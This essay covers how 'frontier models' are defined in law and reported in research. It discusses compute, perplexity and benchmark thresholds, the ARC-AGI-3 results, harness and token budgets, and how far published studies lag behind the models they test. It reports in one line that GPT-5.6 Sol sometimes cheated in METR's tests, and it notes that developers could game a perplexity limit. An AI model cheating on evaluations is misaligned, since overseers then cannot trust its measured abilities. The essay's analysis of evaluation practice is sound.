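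Using the indices in a legal definition is difficult in practice because private organisations own them and keep changing them, as Artificial Analysis did in October. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation may adopt an outside standard only in a specified version. Congress can write a statute that adopts later versions automatically, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published list of medicines. But a statute like that for AI would let a testing company change who was regulated by replacing a few benchmarks.

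The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, has proposed that a federal standards body keep a list of tested capabilities. This would avoid the problem of private ownership, and it is closer to what legislators worry about than a general score. A small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 could qualify because of its biology capabilities, even if it did poorly at coding. But developers would not know before training whether a model would qualify, and somebody would have to decide which models to test. The list therefore works best with a compute threshold as the first filter. Regulators would also need the power to test a model below the threshold when they had reason to suspect it had a listed capability.

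*Legal Considerations* also raises the possibility of defining frontier models as the ones regulators do not yet understand. American law treats chemicals similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances that manufacturers have made in the United States, and anything missing from it counts as new and needs approval. A model would leave the frontier category once officials knew enough about its abilities and risks. This definition matches one of the main reasons for worrying about new models, but it needs a procedure for deciding when a model is familiar. It also fits AI less well than chemistry, because a known model can gain abilities from better tools and further training, while a chemical's properties stay the same. And a model that officials understand well and consider dangerous would fall outside the definition.

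### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Compute measures what goes into a model, and benchmarks measure what it can do at the end. Pre-training loss comes in between. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

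Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In November 2026, The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

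When a developer finds a better algorithm or cleaner data, the model predicts text better and its perplexity falls, even if its training compute stays the same. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore have the advantage of not going out of date in the way that 10^26 operations does. Perplexity also falls fairly smoothly as training runs grow, so developers can predict it from smaller runs, and it can still measure improvement in models that answer nearly every question on an ordinary benchmark correctly.

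Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity does not capture much of what makes current models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software or solving scientific problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, because a company that had reached the limit could leave its pre-trained model alone and put its computing into later training, which the limit did not cover.

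His other objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Companies usually have a reason to make their models look better than they are on benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. A company could train its model further to worsen its predictions on the test text without harming its coding ability. Even honest developers would need a common method, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the other uses 200 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but regulators would still have to choose a text that no model had seen in training.

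Perplexity misses much of the improvement in models' capabilities, according to an estimate on the forum LessWrong. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75%. This suggests that a strict limit on perplexity would have slowed progress by around half.

The figure may not apply to the companies that such a limit is meant for. It comes from open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private. Those companies may rely more on reinforcement learning, which would make perplexity a worse guide to their progress. But some open-weight developers have probably gained ability by distilling stronger private models, which whoever is in the lead cannot do. The estimate also describes a period when developers had no reason to avoid lowering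 perplexity. Under a binding limit, they would look harder for improvements that it did not count, so half is probably an optimistic guess at how much such a limit would slow them down.

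## What a result about "frontier models" tells the reader

Journalists and researchers also use "frontier models" and "cutting-edge AI" when they report what AI can or cannot do. A headline such as "frontier models cannot do this" doesn't tell readers when the test took place, who had access to the models, what software they were used with or how much computing power they could use, any of which can reverse the result.

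One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that people can solve all the games. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

### Eight months on one test

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier system that ARC Prize tried scored under 1%. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores then rose quickly.

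| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Not given here |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By the end of July 2026 | 7.8% | Not given here |
| Claude Opus 5 | By the end of July 2026 | 30.2% | Not given here |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

"Frontier models cannot do ARC-AGI-3" was therefore a fair summary in March but badly out of date by September. "AI can do ARC-AGI-3" would still be misleading, because some brand new models score below 3%. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores by date, shows 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, in November.

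### A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

The date of a result matters more when the result is about safety. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work that could be misused. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

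Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, its rate was 69%, compared with 55% for the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean AI reduced the chance of success.

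This result does not establish that frontier AI does not help novices in the laboratory, even for the models tested. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them.

Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had overtaken those models, so the trial cannot show how much a model from late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

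Some of the findings may hold for longer. The models did well on written biology tests, but participants struggled to get accurate answers from them on the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This gap between tests and practice is a reason to be cautious about claims that a newer model would help novices when the only evidence is a written or automated test. It is equally a reason to repeat the trial, since nobody can tell from the old one whether the gap has closed.

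### How far published studies lag

A six-month wait between the end of an experiment and its publication is short. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. The share of publications testing a model at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026, when the median age was 531 days. A study of Claude Opus 4.6 published when the model reached that age would appear in the summer of 2027. It might report a score near zero on ARC-AGI-3 more than six months after another model reached 100%.

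More careful methods can lengthen the delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. A doctor who trusts only randomised trials will therefore have good evidence about old models but very little about the ones patients are using.

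Age accounts for only part of a tested model's distance from the frontier, because many researchers test a company's cheaper model when a better one is available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure the whole distance. They searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. Where they could, they looked up the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

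The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best model on the day of the test, so publication delays cannot account for the gap. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The gap between tested models and the best models was also growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, or the estimated dates may often have been too late, which would make the models look further behind than they were.

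The wording of these papers hides the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. They imagine a study of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with no web search and no reasoning mode. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Nobody has lied, but a clinician who reads the headline could easily conclude that today's best models fail too. That conclusion might be true. As Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, a finding is not false just because the model tested was behind the frontier, and only a new test would show whether today's best models also fail.

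### Models that outsiders could not test

Most researchers may not be able to use the best model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. A university team could have tested every model on sale that month and published an accurate paper about "frontier models" that left out the most important one for cybersecurity.

Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier as the best publicly available model, which excludes Mythos Preview too. Their search ended on 1 April, but a similar audit of later papers would understate how far some of the tested models were behind the best model.

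Restrictions on access can also last only days. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Companies use other models only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders may learn what these can do only after something goes wrong. Readers should therefore usually take "No frontier model can do this" to mean "no model that we could get access to did this".

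Two people can also have different access to the same model. Hong and colleagues' participants used models without the safety classifiers that companies add to block dangerous requests. This suits a study of what the models could contribute, but members of the public using the same models with those classifiers might have received less help.

### The software around the model

A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it each task, store what it has done and give it tools. The harness is part of the test setup. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

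Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The setup can change which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, with 81.2%, but its best listed score, 97.72%, is below Astra's 100%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the two models are level on Epoch AI's general index.

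OpenAI had complained in July about the standard setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

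The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapter shows more of what a customer could get. Someone assessing danger should care most about the best setup an attacker could build. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is better than publishing only one.

Those labels are easily lost. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that does not name the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for relying on the higher figure. Fortune (2026) found that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% and the published version 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, Astra with the adapter scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from the maximum-effort score to the high-effort one.

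A good setup can also make up for a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition with an open model running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts and recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The result shows that a model well behind the leaders can do something that the leaders could not do in March. It is not evidence that the open model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because the competition used different games and Frieder had trained the model further.

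A result also depends on how the test is scored. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

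### How much computing the model may use

Most tests stop a model after it has processed a certain number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied what happens when testers raise that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it until the limit was at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that frontier models could not do it.

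Low token limits reduce measured performance most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to about 14 hours. Measured improvement across the past year's models was also about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

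Extra computing does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But if a model's score is still rising when the test ends, that score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

It is harder to show that a model cannot do a task than to show that it can. One success proves that the model can do the task under some conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed within the limits the tester set. A report of success should still state the budget, because readers will want to know who could afford the same result.

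Running a model at a high reasoning setting does not necessarily cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model cost about $26,000 to run on the standard setup at maximum effort and scored 62.7%. With reasoning turned off, it cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%. A report should therefore give both the setting and the amount spent.

### The case for the short label

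Writers still have good reasons to say "frontier models". The phrase is short, and many readers who have never heard of Claude Opus 4.6 learn more from being told that it was among the best models of its time. Model names also date quickly, so an article that lists them can look old by the time it is printed.

Sometimes a general claim about frontier models is the accurate one. If every leading model scores under 1% on a test, as happened in March 2026, a headline naming only one would suggest that the others had done better. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, says that a 500-day-old study may still be the best account of what it measured, while a benchmark result can mislead after 20 days if its setup is missing. The audit objects to conclusions worded as if they described present abilities when the evidence comes from a much older system.

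That argument justifies using the label as a summary, but not as a substitute for the details. Leaving out a model's name makes it harder to notice how old the result is. A date solves much of this problem in two or three words, and Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title. The details can go in the text. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for research papers, which is too long for a news story but reasonable for a methods section.

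Expert bodies also leave out details. AISI's article reports that "one recent frontier model" went from cyber tasks of about 40 minutes to tasks of about four hours when it had more tokens. The article gives both token budgets but does not name the model, so readers cannot tell whether they can use it or whether a later model has overtaken it. AISI may have had a good reason to withhold the name, such as an agreement with the developer.

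### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a newspaper had printed this sentence in early September 2026:

> Frontier models still struggle to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

GPT-6 Astra's standard score supported it and its adapter score contradicted it, and ARC Prize published both on the same day. A more complete version would be:

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in results published on 3 September 2026, the best result any model had achieved with the standard setup. The test used maximum reasoning effort and cost about $26,000. At the time, only selected organisations had access to the model.

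The next sentence should add that Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 at high effort with OpenAI's own memory features. Without that result, readers would know how Astra compared with other models but not how well it could score.

The full version is too long for a headline, but "GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on standard ARC-AGI-3 test" would fit and is shorter than the vague sentence. Someone who reads the full version in December and knows that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 81.2% on the same setup can see that GPT-6 Astra is now 18.5 points behind.
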